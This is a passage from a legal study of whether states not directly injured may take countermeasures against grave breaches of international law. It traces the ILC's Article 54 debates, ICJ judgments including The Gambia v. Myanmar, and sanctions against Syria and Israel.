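Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist, brought to the project the idea that a grave breach concerns every state. He directed the work in the 1960s and 1970s as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts on a topic, and proposed separating "international crimes" from ordinary wrongful acts, which he called delicts. The Commission kept this distinction in the draft it provisionally adopted in 1996. As Asada recounts, that draft defined a crime as the breach of an obligation essential to the fundamental interests of the international community, and treated every other state as injured by it. According to Dawidowicz, Ago had concluded in the 1970s that existing law left enforcement of such obligations to the organised international community, above all the Security Council, rather than to each state alone.

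The 1996 draft implicitly departed from Ago's position. It allowed injured states to take countermeasures and defined an injured state so broadly that any state could have taken them over any violation of human rights. James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who became Special Rapporteur in 1997, told the Commission that this was far too wide.

Crawford also had doubts about the word "crime". He argued that punishing a state would hurt its population, which was often the government's main victim. A system of penalties also requires due process and courts with compulsory jurisdiction, which states do not have among themselves. Individual leaders could face trial instead, for example under the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. The Commission had set the term "crime" aside in 1998 because its members could not agree on it. It decided to find out whether obligations erga omnes,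 peremptory norms and a category of especially serious breaches could serve the same purpose.

In Crawford's view, what states could do about a serious breach that had not injured them depended on who the victim was. If one state attacked another, the attacked state should control the response and others should only assist it. If a government massacred its own people, as in Cambodia, no victim state existed to ask for help, so other states had to be able to act without a request. Damage to the global climate might have no identifiable victim, and in that case he claimed only that states should at least be able to demand that the breach stop.

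He acknowledged that custom did not yet support all of this. For breaches with no victim state, he described the practice as "embryonic, partial, not clearly universal, and controversial" and the opinio juris as unclear. He told the Commission that it could simply adopt a saving clause, which would leave the question open, but he preferred to put a concrete proposal to governments and decide after hearing from them.

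### What draft Article 54 allowed

The Commission's Drafting Committee combined Crawford's two proposals in draft Article 54, which had three paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 let a non-injured state take countermeasures "at the request and on behalf of" an injured state, to the extent that the injured state could take them itself. It covered obligations owed to all states and obligations owed to the parties to a treaty in their common interest. Crawford compared this to collective self-defence. For example, if several states had a treaty protecting a shared sea, one of them might illegally discharge waste that ruined another's fishery. The injured state could then ask the other parties for help, and they could suspend their aviation agreements with the polluter. The breach did not have to be grave, and some members of the Commission objected that proportionality would then be the only limit on what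 non-injured states could do.

Paragraph 2 let any state take countermeasures after a serious breach, without a request from another state, "in the interest of the beneficiaries of the obligation breached". A serious breach meant a gross or systematic failure to fulfil an obligation owed to the international community as a whole and essential to its fundamental interests. The failure also had to risk substantial harm to those interests. Crawford had proposed this right only for breaches that injured no individual state, such as a genocide within a country's borders, but the Drafting Committee left that restriction out. As worded, paragraph 2 would have allowed any state to take countermeasures over an invasion even if the invaded state had not asked for them.

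Under paragraph 3, states that took countermeasures together had to cooperate to ensure they met the usual conditions, including proportionality. This partly addressed the problem that forty states could each impose a moderate measure and the total could still be disproportionate. The states had to consider the total effect together, but the paragraph named no one to assess it and had no rule for what would happen if they disagreed.

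The draft was narrower than its critics sometimes implied. Neither paragraph 1 nor paragraph 2 applied to the breach of a treaty protecting a common interest if no other party was injured and the obligation was not also owed to the international community as a whole. The other parties could demand that the breach stop, but the draft did not allow them to take countermeasures.

### The argument in the Commission

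Some members fiercely opposed the scheme. Dawidowicz reports from the records that they called third-party countermeasures "completely invented", a "lex horrenda" (an appalling law) and an invitation to chaos that would legitimise "vigilantism". They argued that the supposed practice came from a small, mostly Western group of states that chose its targets selectively and often did not call its measures countermeasures. They also expected a right to peaceful coercion to extend eventually to force. Others would accept collective measures only through a competent international organisation, and objected to letting a group of countries act outside any institution.

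Supporters replied that the Security Council often failed to act. One view in the Commission was that leaving breaches of obligations erga omnes entirely to the United Nations "bordered on cynicism". Supporters also cited Kosovo, over which NATO had bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation. A member suggested that a workable system of peaceful countermeasures would make it harder for governments to claim that they had exhausted every alternative to force, a concern Crawford shared. Kosovo is an awkward example, however, because the European flight ban and asset freeze of 1998 did not prevent the bombing. Those measures were arguably late and fairly mild, but they hardly show that countermeasures prevent wars.

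Members also suggested compromises, which were to reserve the right to states of the same region, to require states to use any available collective procedure first, or to limit the purpose of the measures to stopping the breach. Crawford resisted the last of these because the consequences of a crime against humanity can continue after the crime itself has stopped. For example, a government that has driven out part of its population may stop the expulsions but still refuse to let those people return.

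At the end of the debate, Crawford concluded that his proposals had significant approval. He thought state practice clearly supported letting a state with a legal interest assist an injured state. The Commission attached the draft to its 2000 report, and governments commented on it in writing and in the General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee.

### What governments said

| Position | Governments |
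|---|---|
| Delete the article or replace it with a saving clause | Britain, China, Cuba, Israel, Japan, Mexico, United States |
| Stressed the risk of abuse | Botswana, Cyprus, Greece, Guatemala, Hungary, Iran, Iraq, Slovakia, South Korea, Tanzania |
| Wanted tighter limits, institutional control or more work | Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Indonesia, Jordan, Slovenia, the Nordic states |
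| Accepted the article, some with amendments | Australia, Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, France, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, and South Africa for the Southern African Development Community |
| Accepted it for serious breaches only | Russia |
| Unclear | India, Sierra Leone |

Governments with little else in common wanted the article removed. China argued that only an injured state could take countermeasures and that the draft offered a further pretext for power politics. Cuba thought the article went well beyond even the progressive development of the law, the Commission's term for proposing new rules. Israel considered it unwarranted and destabilising. According to Dawidowicz, the United States and Britain similarly described third-party countermeasures as "highly destabilizing" and as an inappropriate way to enforce fundamental norms.

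*Fourth report on State responsibility* (Crawford, 2001) set out the written comments article by article. Japan wrote that paragraph 1 had no basis in international law. Mexico argued that countermeasures were an exceptional remedy for injured states alone and that the draft did not adequately reflect the role of the United Nations. It also opposed the compromise of a saving clause. It did not want the Commission to regulate countermeasures at all, because it thought regulation would tend to legitimise them.

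Governments well beyond this group also feared abuse. Botswana warned that powerful states could use the article against a weaker state that they disliked for other reasons. Several of these governments, including Greece and Tanzania, objected to countermeasures in general.

Some states raised a more technical worry about the Security Council. Greece proposed that states should take no unilateral countermeasures once the Council was dealing with a matter. Iran wanted the United Nations to coordinate countermeasures, and Austria asked how they would relate to Council action. Crawford thought that a general article preserving the UN Charter dealt with binding Council decisions, and he left Austria's request for more precise wording to the Drafting Committee. Such an article covers cases where the Council orders something incompatible with a countermeasure, but it leaves open what states may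 do while the Council is discussing a crisis and a veto prevents any decision, which is when they are most likely to act alone.

Russia's delegation said that countermeasures at an injured state's request would let big powers act as "international policemen", but it made an exception for serious breaches. It therefore seems to have accepted the broader right in paragraph 2 while rejecting paragraph 1, although it also criticised the draft article that defined serious breaches. France went further in its written comments, saying that states should be free to respond to a serious breach whether or not an injured state had asked them to, and without being bound by the conditions that applied to the injured state.

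Spain called the draft "correct", Italy suggested it go further, and Chile and Costa Rica accepted countermeasures by non-injured states for breaches of obligations erga omnes. Others attached conditions. Austria wanted to allow countermeasures only after demands had failed, possibly with a duty to negotiate joint measures. Germany and Argentina, which had not clearly endorsed the article, wanted non-injured states to have fewer options than injured ones. Poland saw a trend towards such a right but noted important opposition to it and called for some international control.

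### Did most governments reject it?

Christian Tams, a German scholar of obligations erga omnes, argues that Crawford misread these comments. In Tams's view, more governments accepted countermeasures by all states after serious breaches, expressly or by implication, than criticized them, and most governments could have tolerated the draft.

The same statements support the opposite conclusion if one counts governments that warned of abuse as opponents. Seven governments wanted the article deleted or replaced and ten more stressed the risk of abuse, while ten broadly accepted it. The result therefore depends on how one classifies governments that asked for safeguards or expressed unease. Tams's reading is plausible for some of them, such as Germany and Argentina, because a government that asks for limits on a right has usually accepted that the right may exist. But Greece and Tanzania objected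 even to countermeasures by the injured state, so it is hard to count them as implied supporters of third-party countermeasures.

Statements made on behalf of groups make the count even less reliable. Denmark spoke for all the Nordic states but did not comment specifically on draft Article 54. South Africa, speaking for the Southern African Development Community, seemed to favour the article, but two of the community's members, Botswana and Tanzania, were among its critics. Even counting every member of both groups, the governments in the table made up little more than a quarter of the UN's 189 members at the time.

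The evidence is better on whether governments thought the right already existed. The Netherlands accepted the draft but called it innovative, Jordan described collective countermeasures as a new concept, and Argentina classed the article as progressive development. Even sympathetic governments described the rule as new, so their support is evidence of what they would accept, not of what custom already allowed. Tams may well be right that the Commission could have kept the article, but it would largely have been a proposal for new law.

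Britain, the United States and Japan may have rejected paragraph 2 partly because they opposed special rules for serious breaches. Paragraph 2 depended on the separate draft chapter on serious breaches, which all three states also wanted to delete. Some members of the Commission regarded that chapter as Ago's "crimes" brought in "through the back door". Opposition to the chapter cannot explain the three states' whole position, since paragraph 1 did not depend on it and Japan attacked paragraph 1 separately.

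### The saving clause of 2001

Britain proposed a saving clause, the United States supported it, and Crawford took it up. Dawidowicz attributes Crawford's retreat mainly to strong opposition from a few influential states and to Crawford's concern that the dispute could endanger approval of the 2001 Articles as a whole. Keeping only paragraph 1, the more cautious half of the draft, would not have been an easy compromise either, because Japan, Mexico and Russia had all objected to it.

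The Drafting Committee held nineteen meetings on the 2001 Articles between 3 and 23 May 2001. Its chairman, Tomka, reported in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* that the committee had worked from understandings already reached in the Commission on countermeasures, serious breaches and the settlement of disputes. On 12 December, the General Assembly took note of the finished text in Resolution 56/83 (Tams 2002).

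The final Article 54 provides that the chapter on countermeasures "does not prejudice the right of any State" entitled to invoke responsibility under Article 48 "to take lawful measures" against the wrongdoer. The measures must be taken to end the breach and secure reparation for the injured state or the other beneficiaries of the obligation. The 2000 draft was titled "Countermeasures by States other than the injured State", but the final title uses "measures" instead of "countermeasures".

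In the commentary to Article 54, the Commission explained that it wrote "lawful measures" so as not to prejudice any position on the question. The phrase is deliberately circular. Article 54 preserves the right of non-injured states to take countermeasures if custom allows them, and otherwise covers only acts such as retorsion. The Commission certainly had countermeasures in mind, as their supporters can argue, because nobody doubts that retorsion is lawful and it needs no saving clause. But the Commission was addressing a dispute about whether such countermeasures were lawful, and the word "lawful" does not resolve it.

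Article 49 of the 2001 Articles mentions only "an injured State", but Article 54 stops a lawyer from arguing that this excludes countermeasures by other states. It gives much less help to a government that has broken a treaty to take such measures. Because Article 54 is neutral on whether the right exists, that government still has to show that custom excuses the breach.

The Commission gave its reasons for stopping there in the commentary. After listing the six episodes from Uganda to Yugoslavia, it described practice as sparse and limited to a small number of states, and the law as uncertain. It found "no clearly recognized entitlement" of non-injured states to take countermeasures in the collective interest, so it left the matter "to the further development of international law". The Commission therefore found that the right had not been established, which is weaker than finding that it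 did not exist.

The commentary also records that, where one state was identifiably the main victim, others had acted at its request and on its behalf. This is close to paragraph 1 of the abandoned draft. But only the measures against Argentina over the Falklands and against Iraq over Kuwait involved such a victim, and the commentary mentions Kuwait's consent but no request from it. The generalisation therefore depends heavily on the Falklands case.

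### Later work, from 2005 to 2025

In 2005, the Institut de droit international, a private association of international lawyers, endorsed countermeasures by individual non-injured states at its session in Kraków, as Dawidowicz notes. The resolution deals with a "widely acknowledged grave breach" of an obligation erga omnes, a threshold close to the "gross and well-attested breach" that Crawford had proposed in 2000. Such a threshold addresses one of the main fears about abuse, since a state could not act on an accusation that nobody else believed. The resolution is evidence of what distinguished lawyers considered sound law, but it is not state practice, since they did not speak for governments.

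The Commission returned to the question in its articles on the responsibility of international organisations, completed in 2011. Despite ten more years of sanctions, it still did not recognise the right. It included a similar saving clause, Article 57, for similar reasons, according to Asada. Neither set of articles covers what an organisation such as the European Union may do to a state. The 2011 clause concerns measures against an organisation that has broken the law, and the Commission excluded action by international organisations from the 2001 Articles.

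In 2025 the Commission published, as an annex to its annual report, Asada's proposal for new work on obligations erga omnes. He wants the Commission to clarify which obligations are erga omnes and what follows when a state breaches one, including which states may sue and whether others must refuse to recognise the results. But he advises it to leave countermeasures out. He writes that practice continues to accumulate but is controversial, and that the question of its legality is becoming more political.

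Asada's advice is understandable after what happened in 2000, but following it would leave an odd gap. He himself warns that international relations could become less stable if nobody knows which obligations are owed to all, partly because a breach might expose a state to countermeasures from any other. From a study limited as he suggests, a government could learn that its conduct concerned every state, but not whether those states could lawfully suspend their treaties with it.

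## The International Court of Justice: Nicaragua v. United States and The Gambia v. Myanmar

The International Court of Justice has never decided a case in which a state defended its conduct as a third-party countermeasure. It came closest in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), where it rejected such a defence even though the United States had not raised it. In later cases the Court has let non-injured states sue over breaches of obligations owed to all parties to a treaty. Supporters of third-party countermeasures can now argue from those judgments that a state that may sue over a breach has a legal interest in stopping it.

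### Paragraph 249 of the Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mined Nicaraguan ports. When Nicaragua sued, the United States pleaded collective self-defence, saying that Nicaragua was supplying weapons to rebels in El Salvador and had carried out attacks in Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court rejected this plea, partly because supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. The United States had withdrawn from the case after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, so the judges also considered whether the law of countermeasures could have excused its conduct.

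In paragraph 249 of its Nicaragua judgment, the Court held that even if Nicaragua had done everything alleged, its acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the victims, El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica. Those acts did not entitle the United States, as a third state, to take countermeasures, and they "particularly could not justify intervention involving the use of force".

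No state may use force as a countermeasure, so the paragraph matters today only if it also covers peaceful measures. The word "particularly" suggests that it does, because it presents forcible intervention as the worst case of something already ruled out. The facts also support this reading. The Chatham House paper notes that the American measures included non-forcible ones, such as intelligence and financial support for the contras. The Court had held that merely funding the contras was unlawful intervention but not a use of force, and it did not exempt the funding from its statement about countermeasures.

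The same paper suggests a narrower reading, in which the Court rejected only this particular defence because the United States may not have met the conditions for countermeasures. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because the judges did not mention a missing demand or notice in that paragraph. They rejected the defence because the United States was not the victim.

A better reason to read paragraph 249 narrowly is that the Court did not consider obligations owed to all states. It treated Nicaragua's alleged wrongs as a matter between Nicaragua and three neighbours, although it had named aggression as a breach of such an obligation in *Barcelona Traction*. It cited no practice on third-party countermeasures and heard no argument on them from the United States, which stood to benefit. Its judgments also bind only the parties to the case. The International Law Commission knew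 of the judgment but still called the law uncertain in 2001, which suggests it did not think the question was settled.

Paragraph 249 is therefore evidence against a general right of non-injured states to take countermeasures, even peaceful ones. It is much weaker evidence against such a right in cases of genocide or apartheid, where there may be no injured state to act instead.

### Suing without an injury

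The Court first upheld a non-injured state's standing to bring a claim in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, was accused of torture and living in Senegal, and Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite him. Belgium claimed a special interest because it had requested his extradition. The Court did not decide whether that interest existed, because it held that all parties to the Convention against Torture had a common interest in compliance and that this was enough for Belgium to sue.

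*The Gambia v. Myanmar* was a clearer test because the applicant claimed no special interest. In 2016 and 2017 Myanmar's forces carried out "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a West African state, sued in November 2019 under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets parties take disputes about the treaty to the Court. The 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) backed the case.

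Myanmar argued that a right to invoke another state's responsibility did not include a right to sue. It said that only a specially affected state could sue, and that Bangladesh was the most natural applicant. But Bangladesh had entered a reservation to Article IX when it joined the Convention, and Myanmar claimed that this barred non-injured states from suing too. Myanmar also objected that The Gambia could not claim on behalf of people who were not its nationals.

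The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected these arguments by fifteen votes to one. It held that any party to the Genocide Convention could invoke another's responsibility, including by suing, to establish a breach and end it. The judges reasoned that if a special interest were required, in many situations no state could make a claim. A nationality requirement would have a similar effect, because victims of genocide are often nationals of the state that commits it. Bangladesh's position did not affect the rights of the other parties.

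Xue Hanqin, the Chinese judge, cast the only vote against. In the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue* (2022), she described the case as a public-interest action disguised as a dispute between two states. The OIC had decided to go to court and was paying for the case, although only states can be parties there. In her view, an applicant needs some territorial, national or other link to the alleged acts, and a state without one has to rely on evidence that others have collected. She also warned that a judgment would bind only The Gambia and Myanmar, so other parties to the Convention could sue Myanmar again over the same events.

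Her best evidence comes from the 1948 negotiations. A Belgian and British draft of Article IX would have let "any of the High Contracting Parties" bring a dispute to the Court. India feared that an unfriendly state could use this to make vague accusations of genocide and proposed the narrower phrase "any of the parties to the dispute", which the negotiators accepted. The United States said it would object if the article allowed claims over injuries that a state inflicted on its own subjects.

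This history makes it doubtful that the drafters intended a case like The Gambia's. But the text they adopted does not require a party to the dispute to have suffered an injury. Under Xue's reading, the Court also could not hear claims over the most typical kind of genocide, which a government commits against its own population. The majority's interpretation fits the treaty's purpose better, even if it probably goes beyond what several governments expected in 1948.

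The Gambia called itself an injured state, arguing that the breach of an obligation owed to all parties injures all of them. The Court declined to examine that claim. If the Court had accepted it, The Gambia could have argued that Article 49 gave it an injured state's right to take countermeasures. Kress (2022), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, observed that the Court has never adopted the Commission's distinction between injured and non-injured states and speaks of a "legal interest" in both cases. He also noted that the question of countermeasures was not before the Court. Kress, whom Myanmar had appointed as judge ad hoc, voted with the majority.

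Other states have since brought similar cases. Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria over torture in 2023, and South Africa sued Israel over alleged genocide in Gaza the same year. Asada lists both among the cases in which the Court accepted standing *prima facie*, meaning provisionally, for the purpose of ordering urgent measures. The Court issued its order in South Africa's case on 26 January 2024.

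Standing does not give the Court jurisdiction, however, because a state must still have consented to be sued. Mateus, in *Clarifying Jus Cogens, Erga Omnes and the Place of Third-party Countermeasures*, points to the *East Timor* case (1995). Portugal had sued Australia over its dealings with Indonesia, which then occupied East Timor. The Court agreed that self-determination was a right *erga omnes* but refused to decide the claim because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented.

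### The judgment of 19 November 2026

The Court decided the merits in November 2026, seven years after The Gambia sued, and found that Myanmar had committed genocide. *Standing Is Not Representation* (Bajpai, 2026) gives the vote as nine to six. The Court had never before found that a state had itself committed genocide. In the Bosnian case of 2007, it held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica.

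*ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, by the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of serious crimes in Myanmar, summarises the Court's orders. Myanmar must enact the legislation that the Convention requires, investigate suspects and, where warranted, prosecute and punish them. It must also allow displaced Rohingya to return safely and compensate them. The Court left the amount of compensation to a later phase and gave Myanmar two years to report on what it has restored and what it proposes to pay. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

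The orders on reparation extend the rights of non-injured states. The Commission had admitted that the right to claim reparation for victims, in Article 48, was partly new law, and almost no state had tried to use it. The lawyers Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig write in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court has now ordered reparation on this basis for the first time. The judges did not grant The Gambia's request for an order to give all Rohingya citizenship, which they considered beyond what was appropriate.

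The precedent also supports the argument for countermeasures, but only indirectly. One purpose of countermeasures is to secure reparation, which a non-injured state has a right to demand in a case like this. The Court has not decided whether such a state may withhold performance of its own obligations to Myanmar if the demand fails.

### Does a right to sue imply a right to take countermeasures?

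The argument that standing to sue implies a right to take countermeasures starts from the fact that, for an injured state, both rights rest on its legal interest in performance of the obligation. If The Gambia's interest is sufficient for it to sue, it is not obvious why that interest should have no legal effect outside court. The Court also refused to separate the right to invoke responsibility from the right to sue.

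Supporters of third-party countermeasures can add that the right to sue is often useless. The Gambia could sue Myanmar only because Myanmar had accepted Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction, when it ratified the treaty in 1956. China and the United States have both entered reservations to that article. Many other treaties have no comparable clause, and a state with a legal interest but no court to hear its claim can do little more than protest.

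The main objection is that a court decides whether the respondent broke the law, whereas a state taking countermeasures decides this for itself. In The Gambia's case, the judges tested both sides' evidence and heard witnesses before they imposed any reparation. Countermeasures cause harm before a tribunal has examined the accusation behind them, and a tribunal may never examine it.

The 2026 vote shows how much this can matter. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unsigned guide to the judgment, reports that the six dissenters did not doubt that serious human rights violations had occurred. They disagreed about intent because they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain the operations. A government that had suspended a treaty with Myanmar in 2017 on the ground of genocide would have had to decide alone a question on which fifteen judges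 later split nine to six. It could have reduced the risk of being wrong by relying on the less contested violations of basic human rights. But it would still have borne some risk, and if it was wrong, Myanmar would have suffered the effects of the suspension until somebody established the mistake.

This objection shows that the right to sue cannot by itself establish a right to take third-party countermeasures. It does not prove that such countermeasures are unlawful, since injured states also judge their own cases and may still take countermeasures. The law allows this because an injured state would otherwise have to keep performing its obligations to a state that had wronged it. Non-injured states have a weaker claim to this exception, and there are many more of them than injured states.

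Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures and the ICJ*, takes a middle position. He treats diplomatic claims, lawsuits and countermeasures as different ways to invoke responsibility, all of which require standing. But he accepts that a state with standing for one may lack it for another, and that countermeasures may need stricter conditions, such as a serious breach. This seems right. The Court's cases answer the objection that a non-injured state has no legitimate interest in intervening, but the state must still justify its choice of means under customary law.

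A judgment could also serve as one of those conditions. If the Court finds that Myanmar committed genocide and Myanmar refuses to comply with the judgment, a state taking countermeasures could rely on the Court's finding instead of its own. It would still judge for itself whether its measures were proportionate. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, the winning party can also ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but a permanent member can veto enforcement.

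### Duties of non-recognition and non-assistance

The law may also require states to act against a grave breach. Under Article 41 of the 2001 Articles, every state must cooperate to end a serious breach of a peremptory norm "through lawful means", and must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

The Court has imposed similar duties in advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from UN bodies. The table also includes its 2025 climate opinion, in which it imposed no such duties.

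| Advisory opinion | Obligations the Court called *erga omnes* | Duties of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory, 2004 | Respect for self-determination; certain rules of humanitarian law | Not to recognise the situation created by the wall or help maintain it; to see that obstacles it created to self-determination end |
| Chagos Archipelago, 2019 | Respect for self-determination | To cooperate with the UN in completing the decolonisation of Mauritius |
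| Occupied Palestinian Territory, 2024 | Respect for self-determination; the ban on taking territory by force; certain humanitarian and human rights rules | Not to recognise Israel's unlawful presence or help maintain it, including through trade and investment |
| Climate change, 2025 | Protection of the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions | No Article 41 duties mentioned |

Article 41 limits cooperation to lawful means, which raises the same circular problem as "lawful measures" in Article 54. This weakens a possible argument that a duty to help end a breach must include the means to do so, such as countermeasures. The Court set a similar limit in the 2004 opinion, telling states to act "while respecting the United Nations Charter and international law". In the Bosnian case it likewise held that a state trying to prevent genocide may act only within the limits of international law.

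States can also usually perform the other two duties without breaching any obligation. A government that refuses to recognise an annexation, or stops selling weapons that help an occupying army, normally owes the occupier neither recognition nor weapons. A trade agreement that covers goods from occupied territory is a harder case. If importing those goods helps to maintain the occupation, the government can argue that its duty not to assist overrides the agreement. This legal ground would be separate from countermeasures and would cover only trade that helps maintain the unlawful situation, so a general embargo on the occupying state would still need an excuse. Governments that have restricted trade with Israel since 2024 can therefore cite a duty for some measures without claiming a right to take countermeasures.

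The Court's opinions have left the basis of these duties unclear. In 2004 it derived them from "the character and the importance" of the obligations involved, some of which it had called *erga omnes*, and did not mention peremptory norms. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the *erga omnes* concept concerns states' legal interest in a breach and has nothing to do with imposing substantive duties on them. Pezzano (2026), in *Legal Consequences of Breaches of Peremptory Norms in the ICJ's Advisory Opinions*, defends the results by arguing that the Court implicitly referred to peremptory norms. On this reading, all the obligations at issue arose from such norms, so the Court did not need to distinguish the two concepts.

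The climate opinion supports this reading. Pezzano notes that in it the Court identified, for the first time, obligations *erga omnes* that do not arise from peremptory norms, and did not attach the Article 41 duties to them. The Court described the climate system as a common concern and treated the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border environmental harm as owed to all states. It treated the parties' obligations under the main climate treaties as *erga omnes partes*.

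This greatly widens the range of conduct in which every state has a legal interest. Few governments commit genocide, but many could be accused of regulating emissions inadequately. If a legal interest were enough to justify countermeasures, any state could suspend a trade agreement with a large emitter because it judged that country's climate policy too weak. The opinion therefore strengthens the case for Dawidowicz's stricter conditions, especially a threshold of seriousness. Without that threshold, the right to take countermeasures, which its supporters usually defend with examples such as apartheid and mass murder, would also cover disputes over emissions targets.

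## Syria in 2011 and Israel since 2023: measures by non-Western states

In 2011 most members of the Arab League adopted sanctions against Syria, and since 2023 Turkey, Colombia, Malaysia and others have restricted trade or shipping with Israel. These measures show that third-party enforcement is not only a Western practice, though critics often describe it as one and all the states that acted in the International Law Commission's six episodes were Western. The measures support a customary right to third-party countermeasures only if the governments that took them broke obligations owed to the target state and believed they were entitled to do so.

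### Syria, 2011

Protests against Bashar al-Assad's government began in March 2011, and Syrian forces responded by shooting demonstrators. The 22-member Arab League suspended Syria on 12 November and adopted sanctions on 27 November. Qatar's prime minister, Hamad bin Jassim Al Thani, said that 19 members had approved the sanctions, DW reported. RFE/RL quoted him as saying that members would bar entry to senior Syrian officials, freeze their assets and the government's, end dealings with Syria's central bank, and stop trade with the government except in goods ordinary Syrians needed. Flights between Damascus and Arab capitals would also stop, but The National's *Arab League agrees to sweeping sanctions on Syria* noted that the League had set no date for this.

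Iraq, a neighbour of Syria, abstained from the vote on the sanctions. Lebanon, also a neighbour, voted against them according to The Wall Street Journal (2011), but abstained according to *Syria unrest*, a news report on the same meeting. Al Thani said that Iraq, which accounted for 13 percent of Syria's trade, would refuse to apply the sanctions.

Syria was not a WTO member, so GATT did not protect its trade. But Syria and most of the states that approved the sanctions belonged to the Greater Arab Free Trade Area. Those states probably needed an excuse for halting government trade, unless the free trade agreement contained a suitable exception. For the flight ban, Dawidowicz points to the Damascus Convention, an Arab agreement on liberalising air transport. According to AACO, the Arab airlines' association, it came into force in 2007 after eight ratifications, including those of Syria and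 Lebanon. The other six were Jordan, Morocco, Oman, Palestine, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. A flight ban by those six would have conflicted with a specific treaty, but a ban without a starting date does not yet breach anything.

The League gave reasons that come fairly close to the law of countermeasures. Al Thani hoped that Syria would end the massacres so that the sanctions never had to take effect, and Article 49 requires countermeasures to aim at inducing compliance in this way. In February 2012 the League's ministers reaffirmed the embargo in a resolution that the UN Secretary-General passed to the Security Council (Ban (2012), in *Letter dated 8 March 2012 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*). They called the extreme force used against civilians an offence under international criminal law and accused Syria of violating its undertakings under League resolutions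 and the Arab peace plan. The second accusation complicates the case, because League members could argue that Syria owed those undertakings to them. The ministers did not say which breach justified the embargo, or that it needed justifying.

Turkey, which was not a League member, acted three days after the Cairo meeting. Davutoğlu (2011), in *Press statement by H.E. Mr. Ahmet Davutoğlu, Minister of Foreign Affairs*, announced nine measures and cited a UN inquiry that had found crimes against humanity. Most of the measures were retorsion, since Turkey had no obligation to sell Syria arms, give it new credit or hold meetings of their joint cooperation council, which it suspended until a democratic government took power. Suspending an export bank's loan agreement may have breached that agreement, depending on its terms. The freeze on the Syrian government's assets is the measure most likely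 to have needed a legal excuse.

Davutoğlu made only one measure subject to international law. He said Turkey would stop other countries' weapons from crossing its territory, airspace and waters "to the extent Turkey's international obligations allow". The phrase shows that Turkey considered the law, but it is only weak evidence that Turkey thought Syria's crimes had not released it from its obligations. The obligations he had in mind may well have been owed to other states, for example on passage through the Turkish Straits, and a countermeasure against Syria could not excuse a breach of those.

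In December 2011 Syria suspended its free trade agreement with Turkey and imposed tariffs on Turkish goods, and Turkey responded with tariffs on Syrian goods. By then Turkey could regard Syria as having breached an agreement between them, so its tariffs are not evidence of how non-injured states act.

The EU's measure is legally the clearest of the Syrian group. A 1977 cooperation agreement gave Syrian goods access to the European market, so the EU could not ban Syrian oil without suspending part of the agreement. It did both on 2 September 2011, imposing the ban through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2011/522/CFSP* (2011). The European Commission explained the proposed suspension in recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2011)543* (2011). It relied on the agreement's preamble, which mentions friendly relations in accordance with the principles of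 the UN Charter, but cited no clause that allowed suspension. It also referred to Syria's breaches of "general international law" and proposed that the suspension last until Syria complied again.

That condition matches Articles 49 and 53 almost exactly. The measure therefore closely resembles a third-party countermeasure, although the EU did not call it one. The omission matters because the EU, by presenting the Charter's principles as the basis of the agreement, kept open a different argument, that Syria had undermined the agreement itself. That argument is weak because a preamble normally creates no obligations, but the European Community had made a similar one about Yugoslavia in 1991 and won in its own court.

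The EU also kept the suspension in place after the reason for it had ended. Assad fell in December 2024, and the EU lifted its economic sanctions in the first half of 2025, except those based on security. It formally restored the agreement only on 11 May 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1087 of 11 May 2026 repealing Decision 2011/523/EU* (2026) called the original grounds obsolete. The delay probably did Syria little harm because the sanctions had already been lifted, but a state that took Article 53 seriously would have ended the suspension and the sanctions together.

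Syria protested that its suspension from the Arab League was interference in its affairs, and it withdrew from the activities of the Union for the Mediterranean, a forum of European and Mediterranean states. Its ambassador wrote that the European and Arab measures went against partnership and sovereignty, according to Agence Europe's *Damascus suspends involvement in UfM* (2011).

Dawidowicz treats Syria as his best modern case. After Russia and China vetoed action in the Security Council, a coalition called the Friends of the Syrian People set up a working group on sanctions. In September 2012 sixty states in that group praised members' sanctions as "effective, proportional and coordinated" and urged all states to freeze the assets of Syria's central bank. He argues that only third-party countermeasures can explain such a freeze in legal terms. The word "proportional" supports his argument,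 because retorsion need not be proportionate. But endorsing sanctions is easier than imposing them, and his argument assumes that a government order freezing a central bank's assets breaches the bank's immunity. Lawyers dispute this, and a state that thought the freeze was lawful anyway would not have needed to justify it as a countermeasure.

### Trade and port measures against Israel

Turkey went much further against Israel. In April 2024 it restricted exports of 54 groups of products, and on 2 May it stopped all trade, worth $6.8 billion in 2023. The trade ministry cited a "worsening humanitarian tragedy" and promised to keep the ban until Israel let enough aid into Gaza without interruption (Reuters, *Turkey halts all trade with Israel, cites worsening Palestinian situation*, 2024). Azerbaijani oil still reached Israel by pipeline through Turkey, according to Michalski and Matusiak's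 *Turkey severs its trade relations with Israel* (2024). Turkey had promised Azerbaijan and Georgia that it would keep the pipeline open, and a grievance against Israel could not release it from that promise. Critics in Turkey saw the exemption as proof that the government was less serious than it sounded.

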